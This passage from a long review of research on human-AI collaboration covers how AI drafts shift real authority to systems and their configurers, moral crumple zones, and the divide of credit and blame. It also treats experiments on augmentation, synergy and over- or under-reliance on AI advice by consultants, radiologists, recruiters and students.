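before she subtracts the cost of her effort. Suppose that B is $10,000 and that the manager treats the AI system as his subordinate. If α and e are both 0.5, informing himself is worth $7,500. If a better system raises both to 0.95, it is worth $975. As in the earlier model of checking, a better system gives him less reason to check, and here it also gains real authority without anyone deciding to give it any.

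Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency have the same effect. A boss with many subordinates has less attention for each, and AI gives a manager more reports to approve. A boss who has to decide quickly investigates less, and if she expects the proposal to suit her well enough, she doesn't investigate at all. They add that a subordinate whose interests differ from the boss's might want to submit a proposal late, because the boss is then less likely to overrule it. A colleague who wanted the report approved could have sent it at 9.40 for the same reason.

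Aghion and Tirole wrote about people, and *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that such theories largely predate modern AI. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that an AI agent, unlike a human subordinate, has no interest in gaining authority, so the power goes to whoever designs and configures it. At the fund, a person who told the system to summarise each lease in one line may have influenced the committee's decision more than the manager did. Office rules also matter. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) contrasts a workplace where staff can question an AI's recommendations with one where they must justify overriding them because the recommendations are the default. If the fund requires written reasons for rejecting a draft but none for approving it, a manager with twenty minutes will probably approve it.

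If blame depends on control, it should follow real authority more than formal authority. Compensation can follow a different rule. Aghion and Tirole mention a view in legal writing that a principal with the power to intervene should be liable when the agent can't pay for the damage. An AI system can't pay for anything, so by this reasoning the fund should compensate its pensioners for their loss, even if nobody at the fund deserved much blame.

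### The moral crumple zone

In practice, people often blame whoever was closest to the failure. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of its nearest human operator, who had only limited control over it.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, four minutes and twenty seconds after ice blocked its speed sensors, killing all 228 people on board. The automation had handed control to the pilots, who mishandled a recoverable stall. American news reports focused on the pilots, but Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this plane. The two junior pilots had also spent most of their flying hours monitoring automation.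 Elish also points out that regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so when a handover goes wrong, the failure can only be the pilot's. Similarly, if the fund calls its AI drafts safe because a manager reviews each one, any error that gets out is by definition the manager's failure.

Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its screen had indicated to technicians that it had not delivered the dose. Press reports blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. Elish suggests that the technicians escaped blame because they could not have known about the fault except from patients' reports of pain, and because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had already placed the fault with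 the manufacturer. An AI error in a report may also take months to surface, which gives an employer time to find out how it happened, but the employer may not investigate because the approval form already shows who signed off the report.

How far the manager resembles the pilots depends on whether he could have said no. A pilot can't postpone a stall, but the manager might have asked the committee to move the item to the next meeting. If he could have done so without much trouble, he had more control than the pilots, and some of the blame is fair. If the director would have punished him for the delay or found someone else to sign, he is much closer to a crumple zone. Elish's concept can't settle how to divide the blame, because calling blame misplaced requires an account of where it belongs. Her evidence is about how the press and the public assign blame, mostly in the United States.

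### Credit for good reports and blame for bad ones

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) point out in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* that carelessness is enough to make a person blameworthy for a bad outcome, while credit for a good one takes effort, talent or sacrifice. A manager who spent twenty minutes on an AI's report therefore can't claim much of the credit if it is excellent, but his lack of effort is no defence if it contains a serious error. They expect this to produce "achievement gaps" at work, where people supervise AI systems whose good results don't count as anyone's achievement.

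Their argument sets a lower bar for blame than for credit, but the manager still has to have been careless, judged by what a reasonable person would have done in his place. If he had written on the cover that nobody had checked the leases, the committee would have known not to rely on the date, and it would be hard to call him careless. The argument may also underrate the credit that reviewers deserve. If he had caught the wrong date, he would have shown the sort of skill that earns credit, but he might not have received any, since colleagues rarely hear about errors caught in review.

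Members of the public seem to treat credit and blame differently. Earp, Porsdam Mann, Liu and colleagues asked people in four countries to judge users of language models. Participants generally gave users more credit for good output from a personalised model than from a standard one, but the type of model did not significantly affect blame for harmful output, with a partial exception in China. British participants also blamed people more for using either type of model than for using none. These judgements could still be unfair.

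### Judgements that nobody owns

Dividing credit or blame requires knowing who contributed what. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, argues that human and AI contributions often blend until nobody can separate them, a problem Ye calls contribution dissolution. One person may write every sentence of a report whose central argument came from an AI, while another has an AI write the whole text from their own plan. Asking whether someone used AI doesn't distinguish these cases. Ye would rather ask whether anyone can answer for each important judgement, and calls a judgement "unowned" if no accountable person or institution will stand behind it. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, suggests one way this can happen. Because generative AI systems produce output that resembles human expression, users may treat them as collaborators and defer to their "judgments", even when they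 know that the systems lack understanding.

Ye's first case is peer review, in which researchers assess each other's papers. A reviewer who uses AI to polish her own objections can still defend them. A reviewer who submits AI-written objections he can't evaluate is formally responsible for a judgement that isn't his own. The 2026 policy of the machine-learning conference ICML banned language models for some reviewers and allowed others to use them for comprehension and polishing. The organisers planted hidden prompts to detect violations of the ban, and rejected hundreds of submissions over reviews that appeared to break it. Ye objects that detecting AI use doesn't show which parts of a review the reviewer delegated or whether the reviewer could defend them. An AI-written criticism may be acceptable if the reviewer has independently assessed it and agrees.

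The second case, creative work, has the opposite problem. Ye draws on interviews by Xiao and colleagues in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists used generative AI widely but often kept quiet about it because colleagues might think them lazy or careless. A journalist who checks every fact and stands behind an article may still lose credit for it by admitting to AI help. Hiding the help is therefore sensible for the journalist, but it prevents the newsroom from agreeing on which uses are acceptable. A rule that everyone must disclose AI use could make the concealment worse if people still lose credit for disclosing it.

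Ye proposes that institutions name the judgements for which a person must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the result, answer challenges and take charge of corrections. This would suit the manager better than a signature covering sixty pages. The fund could list the five judgements that matter most to the committee, including the lease on the largest building, and give him the source documents. He would have four minutes for each, which is probably enough to find a date in a lease. The analyst or another colleague would have to take responsibility for the rest, or the report would have to mark it as unchecked.

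But owning a judgement doesn't make it correct. In the dermatology study, physicians who thought a citation supported the AI's wrong answer usually gave up their own correct one, and many could presumably have explained why. The manager could likewise explain and sincerely endorse the 2035 date after reading only the AI's summary of the lease. He has to read the lease itself to catch the error at the checkpoint.

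## Experiments on joint performance

A manager can improve an AI's draft by checking it against the relevant lease before approving it, but may make it worse by overruling it on a hunch. To find out which happens more often, researchers have to measure the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI's help.

Suppose a person alone gets 70% of a set of questions right, the AI gets 85%, and the person gets 80% after seeing the AI's answers. This is augmentation, because the person does better with the AI than without it, but not synergy, because the person could have scored 85% by copying the AI every time. A researcher who never tested the AI alone would report the ten-point gain without knowing that the person with AI help scored five points lower than the AI.

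RAIR and RSR can explain the missing five points. Imagine 1,000 questions, and suppose the person's mistakes have nothing to do with the AI's. Both are right on 595 questions, only the AI on 255, only the person on 105, and neither on 45. If the person accepts 60% of the AI's corrections (RAIR) and keeps 50% of their own right answers when the AI disagrees (RSR), they finish with about 595 + 153 + 52 = 800 right answers. When the AI is the stronger of the two, synergy requires

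(only the person right) × RSR > (only the AI right) × (1 − RAIR)

In this example the person rescues about 52 answers that the AI got wrong and throws away 102 that it got right.

### What 420 papers add up to

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled the published experiments on people working with generative AI. Some experiments counted correct answers, and others recorded the minutes taken or grades for creativity. To compare them, the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores), with a correction for small samples. A positive g always means the first group did better.

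Across 1,955 such results (effect sizes) from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by g = 0.53 (95% interval 0.45 to 0.61). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 70% of people without it. Only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by g = −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). On average, then, the experiments found augmentation but no synergy, and the dermatology study fits this pattern.

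The same three researchers found similar results in 2024, when they pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments and estimated augmentation at 0.64 and synergy at −0.23. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that most of those experiments predate today's leading language models and often used simple classifiers. The 2024 review and the newer one share almost no experiments, which makes their agreement more convincing. Generative AI has not obviously eliminated the shortfall, but the results don't show that it has made it worse, since the new interval includes the old figure and the new estimate shrinks to −0.20 without eight unusual experiments.

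These averages are a poor guide to any particular job. Over 90% of the variation in results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so Vaccaro and colleagues looked for features associated with better results.

- People gained a lot from AI that was better than they were, and had no clear gain from AI that was worse. AI's lead was mostly in decision tasks, where people choose an answer. In creation tasks, where they produce something such as a text, the two performed about equally well alone.
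- Dividing the work, for instance by giving the person and the AI different subtasks, went with more augmentation and more synergy.
- Explanations from the AI went with more augmentation.
- Crowdworkers, whom researchers hire online for small tasks, gained less than other participants.

The result for explanations may have arisen because people followed the AI more often, not because they judged its advice better. If the AI is better than the person, following it more often is enough to produce augmentation. In the hotel-review experiment, explanations made people follow wrong advice more often. The result for division of labour is more interesting because it extends to synergy, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.031). Vaccaro and colleagues, who call these analyses exploratory, tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. Experiments that divide the work may also differ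 from the rest in other ways.

The synergy figure rests on only 54 of the 451 experiments, and researchers who test the AI alone may have chosen unusual tasks. Picking the better performer after seeing the scores also raises the benchmark slightly, because a score inflated by luck is more likely to be picked. For augmentation, small experiments report larger effects, which can happen when small studies with unremarkable results go unpublished, but a standard correction for missing studies found none missing.

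The review also lags behind the technology. It includes only peer-reviewed papers in English, and peer review is slow. For example, a 2023 experiment in which management consultants used GPT-4 appeared in *Organization Science* in 2026. So many of the 420 papers must describe models that few people still use.

AI agents did nearly all the work of the review, from searching for papers to copying out the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and had an AI model from another company recheck samples of the same size. That model agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size. These checks are reassuring but not conclusive, because by the statistical rule that Lijo applies to drafts, a sample of 30 papers without an error is still compatible with errors in almost 10%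 of all papers, and two AI models may overlook the same errors.

### Shared mistakes

Synergy is impossible if the person and the AI fail on the same questions. In the example with 1,000 questions, both are wrong on only 45, so somebody who always picked the better of the two answers would get 955 right. If the person were also wrong on all 150 questions that the AI got wrong, always picking the better answer would yield only 850, the AI's own score.

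In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) measured how closely people's errors resemble those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. On a set of forecasting questions with 7,383 human forecasts, the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96. Part of this correlation may come from the questions, since an event that surprises everyone makes all forecasts miss in the same direction. When people and the models predicted the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was only 0.22. Byun and Wilder also instructed the models to think differently from people, for example by arguing against the obvious answer. Human and AI errors became negatively correlated in only one of twelve combinations of instructions and tasks.

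They also ask when a person who doesn't know how good the AI is can be certain of gaining from it. In their model, the person can be certain only if

γ < δ × n

Here γ is the most that the person's errors and the AI's might vary together, δ is the least that the AI's forecasts might vary with the truth, and n is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is error. If δ is 0.5, γ has to stay below 0.2 for a mediocre forecaster with n = 0.4, and below 0.05 for an expert with n = 0.1. So the better the forecaster, the less their errors can overlap with the AI's. Meeting this condition guarantees only augmentation, an improvement on the person alone, which is easier to achieve than synergy.

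### An experiment that found synergy

In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) had 69 people play a stock-ordering game in a classroom. In each period, players decided how many units of a product to order. They earned a margin on every unit sold and paid to store any left over. The demand figures came from sales at the clothing chain H&M. Every player had three products and a different arrangement for each, in random order, though some didn't finish all three.

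The arrangements combined a person, a language model, and a conventional algorithm that calculates orders from past demand. The researchers also ran the software without people. They scored each game by its profit, as a share of what a shop would earn if it met all demand and had nothing left over.

| Who placed the orders | Share of ideal profit |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 37.6% |
| Person, with the algorithm's advice | 46.6% |
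| Language model, with the algorithm's advice | 48.2% |
| Language model, with the algorithm's advice and a person's guidance every four periods | 46.4% |
| Person, with advice from the algorithm and the language model | 53.4% |

People who saw the language model's recommendation and reasoning, and then placed the order themselves, earned about 10% more than the better of two baselines, the person without the language model and the language model without the person. People without the language model still had the algorithm's advice, which probably made that baseline harder to beat, but the experiment therefore didn't measure what people would have earned unaided.

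A group can show synergy on average even when no individual member does. Suppose one player would score 40 alone, another would score 60, and the AI scores 50. If the weaker player copies the AI and the stronger one ignores it, they average 55. That beats both the AI's score and the players' solo average of 50, but neither player scored higher than the better of their own solo score and the AI's.

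To rule this out, Baek and colleagues compared the spread of scores in different groups. For example, if 70% of people would score 50 or less by their better option, but only 30% score that low when playing with the AI, at least 40% must have gained from the combination. By this method, at least 30% of players gained on one product, 36% on another and 60% on the third. The average gain over each player's better option is less impressive, and was clearly above zero for only one product. Across all three products, it was about two percentage points of ideal profit, compared with five for the group. More than half of the group's gain therefore seems to have come from stronger players ignoring the AI and weaker ones following it. That is still useful, because it means people had some idea of when to follow the AI.

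Players helped most when they noticed something the software had missed. For one product, some orders never arrived. The algorithm, and sometimes the language model, kept counting them as on their way, so players ordered more than recommended. Players also ordered fewer blazers than recommended in summer and more than recommended as autumn approached. The language model could reason this way too, but it didn't always make the same mistakes as the players.

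Several features of the game probably made synergy easier than in most experiments. The person and the AI were almost equally good, so little was lost when one overruled the other. Players could also add twenty units to a recommendation they thought too low, while a physician facing a multiple-choice question has to accept or reject the AI's answer. Players made many decisions in a row, so they could learn from running out of stock and correct the next order. Baek and colleagues didn't test these features separately, so it isn't clear which mattered.

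Baek and colleagues did vary how much authority the person had. When the language model placed the orders and people only gave it guidance every four periods, profit was no higher than when the model worked alone. This fits poorly with the finding that dividing the work is associated with synergy. The benefit may depend on which part of the work the person gets. An order that fails to arrive needs a response in the next period, and a player who can comment only every fourth period may be too late. A better way of passing on guidance might change this result, as Baek and colleagues acknowledge, and so might a stronger model. They used Gemini 3 Flash, and a model that always detected missing orders would leave people less to add. The players also had no money or grades at stake, unlike a buyer for a real shop.

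### The consultants' experiment of 2023

The best-known experiment on AI in professional work tested GPT-4, which is now several generations old. In 2023, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, 2026) gave tasks to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. A third worked without AI, a third had GPT-4, and a third had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. The consultants' bonuses depended partly on whether they took the work seriously.

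About half of the consultants worked on developing a new shoe, completing tasks such as proposing ideas, segmenting the market and drafting a press release. Of the 18 tasks, those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more than those without it. They also worked 25.1% faster, and human graders scored their answers over 30% higher. Consultants who had scored in the bottom half on an earlier task gained more, but the top half gained too.

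The other consultants had to advise a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet that looked complete and notes from interviews with company insiders that contained details that changed the answer. The researchers had adjusted the case until GPT-4 got it wrong when given all the material. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the introduction to prompting. The consultants with AI also finished sooner, which suggests that some skipped the reading that would have corrected GPT-4's answer.

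Graders who didn't know the right answer found the recommendations written with AI more coherent and persuasive, even when they were wrong. An executive reading one would therefore have had less reason to doubt it, even though it was more likely to be wrong.

The experiment showed that the same tool can help skilled people with one task and make them do worse on another that looks about as difficult. It can't show how often either happens, because the researchers chose the shoe tasks to suit GPT-4 and the brand task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. They didn't measure how GPT-4 scored on its own, so the gains on the shoe tasks are evidence only of augmentation, meaning that people did better with AI than without it. On the brand task, most consultants with AI still found the right answer, although GPT-4 tended to point them to the wrong one.

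Newer models have moved the frontier. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Mollick, one of the researchers, describes Anthropic's latest model as close to matching most experts at most intellectual work on a computer, with important gaps. He writes that the gaps are harder to describe and no longer consist of simple errors or made-up facts. If so, they are probably harder to catch.

### What stronger models change

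In some fields, AI alone now does far better than the people it might assist. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) compares its system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases that required asking questions and ordering tests. In MAI-DxO, several AI agents debate the diagnosis, like a panel of doctors. The system was right on 83% of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more ordinary emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), attributes much of the system's improvement to stronger underlying models.

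The physicians' score depends heavily on the resources they are allowed to use and on their expertise. In an earlier version of the test that Margondai and colleagues describe, physicians who couldn't search or consult colleagues averaged 20%. Specialists, who would normally handle such difficult cases, took no part in the new comparison. The cases were simulated, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that they did not show what would happen to patients.

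Microsoft AI compared the system with unaided physicians and did not test the two together. If the physicians' errors on the difficult cases were unrelated to the AI's, only the physician would be right in about 6% of cases and only the AI in about 53%. To achieve synergy by beating the AI alone, even physicians who never gave up a right answer would have to accept more than 88% of the AI's corrections. The physicians in the dermatology study accepted 64%. At that rate, and still without giving up any right answers, the combination would score about 70%, nearly double the physicians' own score but 13 points below the AI's. A stronger AI can therefore increase augmentation while reducing synergy.

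Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, tested models on work its own staff do, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best two models scored 65% on average against the standards the group sets for people. In the November round, described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task. They tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the most important findings, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

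Someone who already does the job well has much more to add here than in the simulated diagnoses. But Epoch AI didn't test its staff working with the models either. An article that meets 82% of the standard might need ten minutes of editing, or it might have the wrong main finding and need rewriting from scratch. Hong's scores therefore don't show whether an employee would finish sooner, or write a better article, by starting from the model's draft.

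## Experiments on whether trust follows reliability

An employee who works from an AI's drafts every week could learn how far to trust them by checking less after a run of good drafts and more after a run of bad ones. But to do this, she has to know which drafts were good. If a client spots a wrong figure the same afternoon, she learns that the draft was wrong, but if nobody spots it, she may assume the draft was right.

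### Advisers with good and bad records

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this kind of learning. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, half about physics and the rest about probability, logic and facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They got about half of the questions right. They then chatted with an adviser about five of the questions and answered those again.

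The researchers told the adviser, usually a language model, which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, it always, half the time or never argued for the correct answer. On the last question, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback.

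| Experiment | Feedback | Switched after AI was always right | Switched after AI was right half the time | Switched after AI was always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

In Experiments 1 and 2, the last question was one that the student felt unsure about. With feedback, students followed an AI with a bad record less often than one with a good record. Without feedback, the record made no difference. Because these two experiments ran at different times, the researchers repeated the comparison in Experiment 3, randomly assigning 420 students to feedback or no feedback. They also made the last question a harder test of the AI's influence by using the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence and having the AI argue for the wrong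 answer. The record again mattered only with feedback. Without feedback, the gap between 38% and 48% is small enough to be chance.

Every student in Experiment 3 started the last question with the right answer, so their RSR is the share who kept it. Among students who got feedback, 79% kept it when the AI had a bad record and 33% when it had a good one. Feedback therefore helped students resist an unreliable AI, but it probably also left them more exposed to a reliable AI's first mistake. Students had some reason to give in to the reliable AI. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, and these students had just learned from the feedback that they had made two such errors themselves.

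Following an AI with a bad record is harder to justify. On a question with two options, an adviser who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because the other answer must be correct. In Experiment 1, 61% of students still switched to the AI's answer after seeing it get all four questions wrong. About 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were.

Students without feedback noticed some bad arguments. On the first four questions of Experiment 3, when the AI disagreed with them, it persuaded 81% when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But rejecting one false claim didn't make them more wary of the next. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Students in Experiment 1 rated the always-wrong AI only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but most of them still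 followed it. Lee and See described this gap between trust and reliance.

Reliance was high from the start. In Experiment 4, which used adults recruited online, 83% of those who disagreed with the AI on the first question switched to its answer. After the AI had given four correct answers, 90% switched, but the rise was not statistically significant. Jones and colleagues conclude that people lose trust in AI rather than gain it. The claim that people lose trust is better supported than the claim that they don't gain it, because a starting rate of 83% left little room for a rise. In an exploratory comparison, they used a fairer starting point, in which the AI was right about as often as on the last question, and a good record seemed to raise reliance from 74% to 90%.

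Some participants in Experiment 4 had a human adviser instead of an AI. Across all conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. On the last question, human advisers with a perfect record persuaded 51% of people, only slightly more than the 45% persuaded by those with a mixed record.

This isn't quite evidence that people trust machines more than people. The instructions mentioned only "an advisor". Most people who had the AI guessed what it was, while those with a human adviser guessed no better than chance. What people guessed made little difference to whether they switched. The human advisers were other participants who often knew little about the question, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Some of these advisers invented facts to support a correct answer, such as that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall.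 An analyst choosing between an AI and an experienced colleague is making a different comparison.

The finding that people don't learn without feedback comes entirely from students at one American university, because everyone in Experiment 4 got feedback. The students earned nothing for being right, and had only five short conversations in one sitting. The advisers were GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which newer models have replaced. They were instructed to defend whichever side the researchers gave them, whereas an AI that makes an honest mistake might back down when questioned. The feedback was immediate and clear, so the experiments don't show how much people would learn from the slower, vaguer feedback that is common at work.

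### Planted errors in longer tasks

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted errors in tasks closer to office work. They had 77 people from two universities rank 15 items by their value for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarise a 700-word science article, and plan a trip to Copenhagen, with fifteen minutes for each task. The AI, based on GPT-4, gave a wrong ranking, changed eleven details of the article and offered twenty false facts about the trip. It defended these errors if anyone questioned them. Participants could check the ranking against common sense, the summary against the article, and the travel advice against the web.

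For the summary and the trip, the researchers measured over-reliance by the share of planted errors left in the final answer. For the ranking, they measured how much worse people did with the AI than without it. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting, and the researchers used software to find sequences of actions that went with high or low over-reliance. They describe five patterns:

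- People who kept many errors in their travel plans copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and didn't edit the text. Those who kept few pasted one to three times and sometimes made changes.
- People who read through the task before doing anything else tended to keep fewer errors in the summary and the travel plan.
- In the ranking task, some people went back to the AI for each item, switching windows three or four times in ten seconds. Those who relied on it less read its answer and then did the ranking themselves.
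- People who kept many errors in the summary scrolled quickly to an obvious place and pasted a long block of text. Those who kept few changed particular words and phrases.
- Nine people who over-relied on the AI's ranking paused, questioned it and then gave in.

The last pattern is the most troubling because these people had noticed something was wrong. In response to the planted claim that matches are crucial for survival on the moon, one participant asked the AI, "But there is no air on the moon?" Another recalled discussing a disagreement with the AI until "it convinced me". The AI's explanation comes from the same source as the error, so asking for one doesn't verify the claim, though it can feel as if it does. Participants in the conversations Jones and colleagues studied had the same problem, since they had nothing outside the chat to confirm their doubts.

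The link between pasting and over-reliance comes partly from the scoring, since anyone who pastes a paragraph with a planted error also puts the error in the final answer. The scores also can't distinguish careful people from people who avoided the AI. Someone who ignored it would have kept none of the planted errors, but would also have used nothing it got right. An employer who used these patterns to monitor staff might therefore reward under-reliance. The fifteen-minute limit may explain some of the haste.

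Users may accept a planted error because they never doubt it, doubt it but don't check, or check and miss it. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, separate these possibilities in a review of 18 studies. Nearly all the studies measured whether people relied on the AI, but few measured whether people had doubted it first. Blanchard and colleagues were interested in AI advisers that carry an organisation's name, such as a company's customer-service chatbot or an employer's internal knowledge tool. An organisation that promotes its adviser as reliable may lead users to assume somebody has already checked the answers. This seems plausible, but the review found little direct evidence on how people treat such advisers.

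### Doctors who gave AI too little weight

People also reject correct AI advice. On the last question of Experiment 4, 22% of the participants who had a wrong answer kept it after the AI gave them the right one. In the dermatology study, physicians rejected correct advice in 36% of the cases where they could have gained from the AI.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the chance that patients had various chest conditions. The radiologists saw an X-ray alone, or with the patient's clinical history, the AI's estimates, or both. The researchers judged all the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. They first released the study in 2023, and the AI was an older image classifier, not a generative system.

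The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates didn't improve their accuracy on average. They hadn't ignored it, since their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's. Nor did they think badly of it. They had seen its output on fifty example patients, and only 16% of those who answered a later survey considered it inaccurate. They simply moved too little. The researchers describe this with odds, where a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. Their model can be written as

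log(final odds) = 0.88 × log(own odds) + 0.26 × log(strength of the AI's evidence)

The strength of the evidence is how many times as likely the AI's estimate is if the patient has the condition as if not. A doctor who combined two independent opinions correctly would give each a weight of 1. If she thinks there is a 20% chance of disease, and the AI's estimate is eight times as likely in a patient with the disease as in one without it, the odds should rise from 1:4 to 2:1, a 67% chance. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she would put the chance at only 34%.

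Giving the AI too little weight can't explain the whole result, because even a small adjustment in the right direction should help a little. The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. If a doctor puts the chance of a rare condition at 50% and the AI puts it at 30%, she becomes more worried, because 30% sounds high for a rare condition. But the AI's estimate is lower than hers and based on the same image, so it should perhaps reassure her. When the AI gave estimates between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised theirs on average, although correct reasoning would have lowered them. The AI therefore made radiologists less accurate when its estimates were uncertain, which cancelled out the benefit when it was confident that a condition was absent.

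The doctors relied on the AI too little overall, but still made some errors by following it. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless doctors can learn to better combine the AI's assessments with their own, most cases should go to either the radiologist or the AI, not both.

The loss can be far larger when ordinary people use a chatbot. Blanchard and colleagues summarise an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. Language models working alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used their usual sources of information. Some may have dismissed a correct suggestion, but others may have left out an important symptom, so the gap does not measure under-reliance alone. The models tested, which included GPT-4o, are now old.

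### Recruiters with better and worse AI

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) examines how people's effort changes as AI improves. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants to interview, based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so each decision had a right answer. Recruiters worked with no AI, an AI that was right about 75% or 85% of the time, or a perfect one. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was, and recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

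Recruiters with the 85% AI spent less time on each application than those with the 75% AI and followed its advice more often. They were also slightly less accurate, but the difference was statistically significant only on a scale that took their confidence into account. Dell'Acqua argues that this happens because better AI gives people less reason to make an effort, as in the models of checking. He concludes that a firm may sometimes get better results from a worse AI.

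Collins (2024), in the blog post *Human-AI collaboration: is it better when the human is asleep at the wheel?*, draws almost the opposite conclusion from the same results. By his calculation, recruiters made the right decision 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. Accepting every recommendation from the better AI would have scored about 85%. Recruiters using it scored more than ten points lower, so they must have overruled it when it was right on at least one application in ten. Collins would take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

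Both readings can be partly right. The recruiters with the better AI did put in less effort, and they also overruled it too often, perhaps because they relied on a quick impression of the application. But the case for deliberately using a worse AI is weak, because no group with an imperfect AI came close to what the better AI achieved alone. Collins also points out that the instructions described one AI as performing "very well" and the other as performing "well", so it isn't clear whether the recruiters were responding to the percentages or the wording. He doubts that a new experiment would reproduce the difference in accuracy, but thinks the differences in time and effort are more likely to appear again.

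### When each error is likelier

Confidence in one's own answer protects against over-reliance, and it causes less under-reliance than one might expect. Jones and colleagues pooled participants' conversations with AI to estimate its effect. The AI would talk 82% of people out of a right answer if they were 50% confident in it, and 60% if they were 90% confident. It would correct 83% of people who started with a wrong answer at 50% confidence, and 77% at 90% confidence. Confidence offered less protection in the radiology experiment, where the AI's estimates helped unsure doctors but made doctors who had confidently ruled out a condition less accurate.

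Expertise is a less dependable safeguard. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade, while people who enjoy thinking hard were somewhat more resistant. Experienced recruiters departed from the AI's advice more often, which helped them with the 75% AI and hurt them with the better ones, so they were not obviously better at judging when to depart from it. Agarwal and colleagues cite later research in which neither experience nor skill reliably predicted which radiologists would benefit from AI. Radiologists who judged their own accuracy realistically gained more.

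Without feedback, people probably keep whatever habit they started with. The students followed their chatbot too readily, and the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. A little feedback may not help much with realistic systems, which are harder to tell apart than the advisers that Jones and colleagues used. The recruiters practised on only eight applications, with feedback on each. On average, the 75% accurate AI would make two mistakes in eight and the 85% accurate AI about one, which is too small a difference to learn from.

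Feedback at work may also expose over-reliance on AI much more often than under-reliance. If the pension-fund analyst leaves the AI's wrong vacancy rate in her report, somebody may eventually complain, but if she deletes one of its correct forecasts, nobody is likely to tell her, because readers never saw it. She could therefore become more suspicious of the AI than its record justifies.

None of these experiments varied workload, so its effect is less certain. Recruiters spent less time on later applications without becoming less accurate, but the whole task took about an hour. The effect of workload may depend on when the AI's output arrives. If a busy analyst starts with a finished draft, accepting it saves time, which makes over-reliance more likely. But a busy radiologist who has already read the X-ray saves time by ignoring the AI's estimates, which made each case take about 4% longer.

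## Experiments on remedies for misplaced trust

Most people at work never learn which of an AI's drafts were right, so a remedy for misplaced trust usually has to work without that feedback. Designers can change what people see before they decide, for instance by adding a warning or an explanation, or they can change how the AI behaves. Making people more cautious is easy, but it is hard to get them to reject more wrong output without also rejecting more of the right output.

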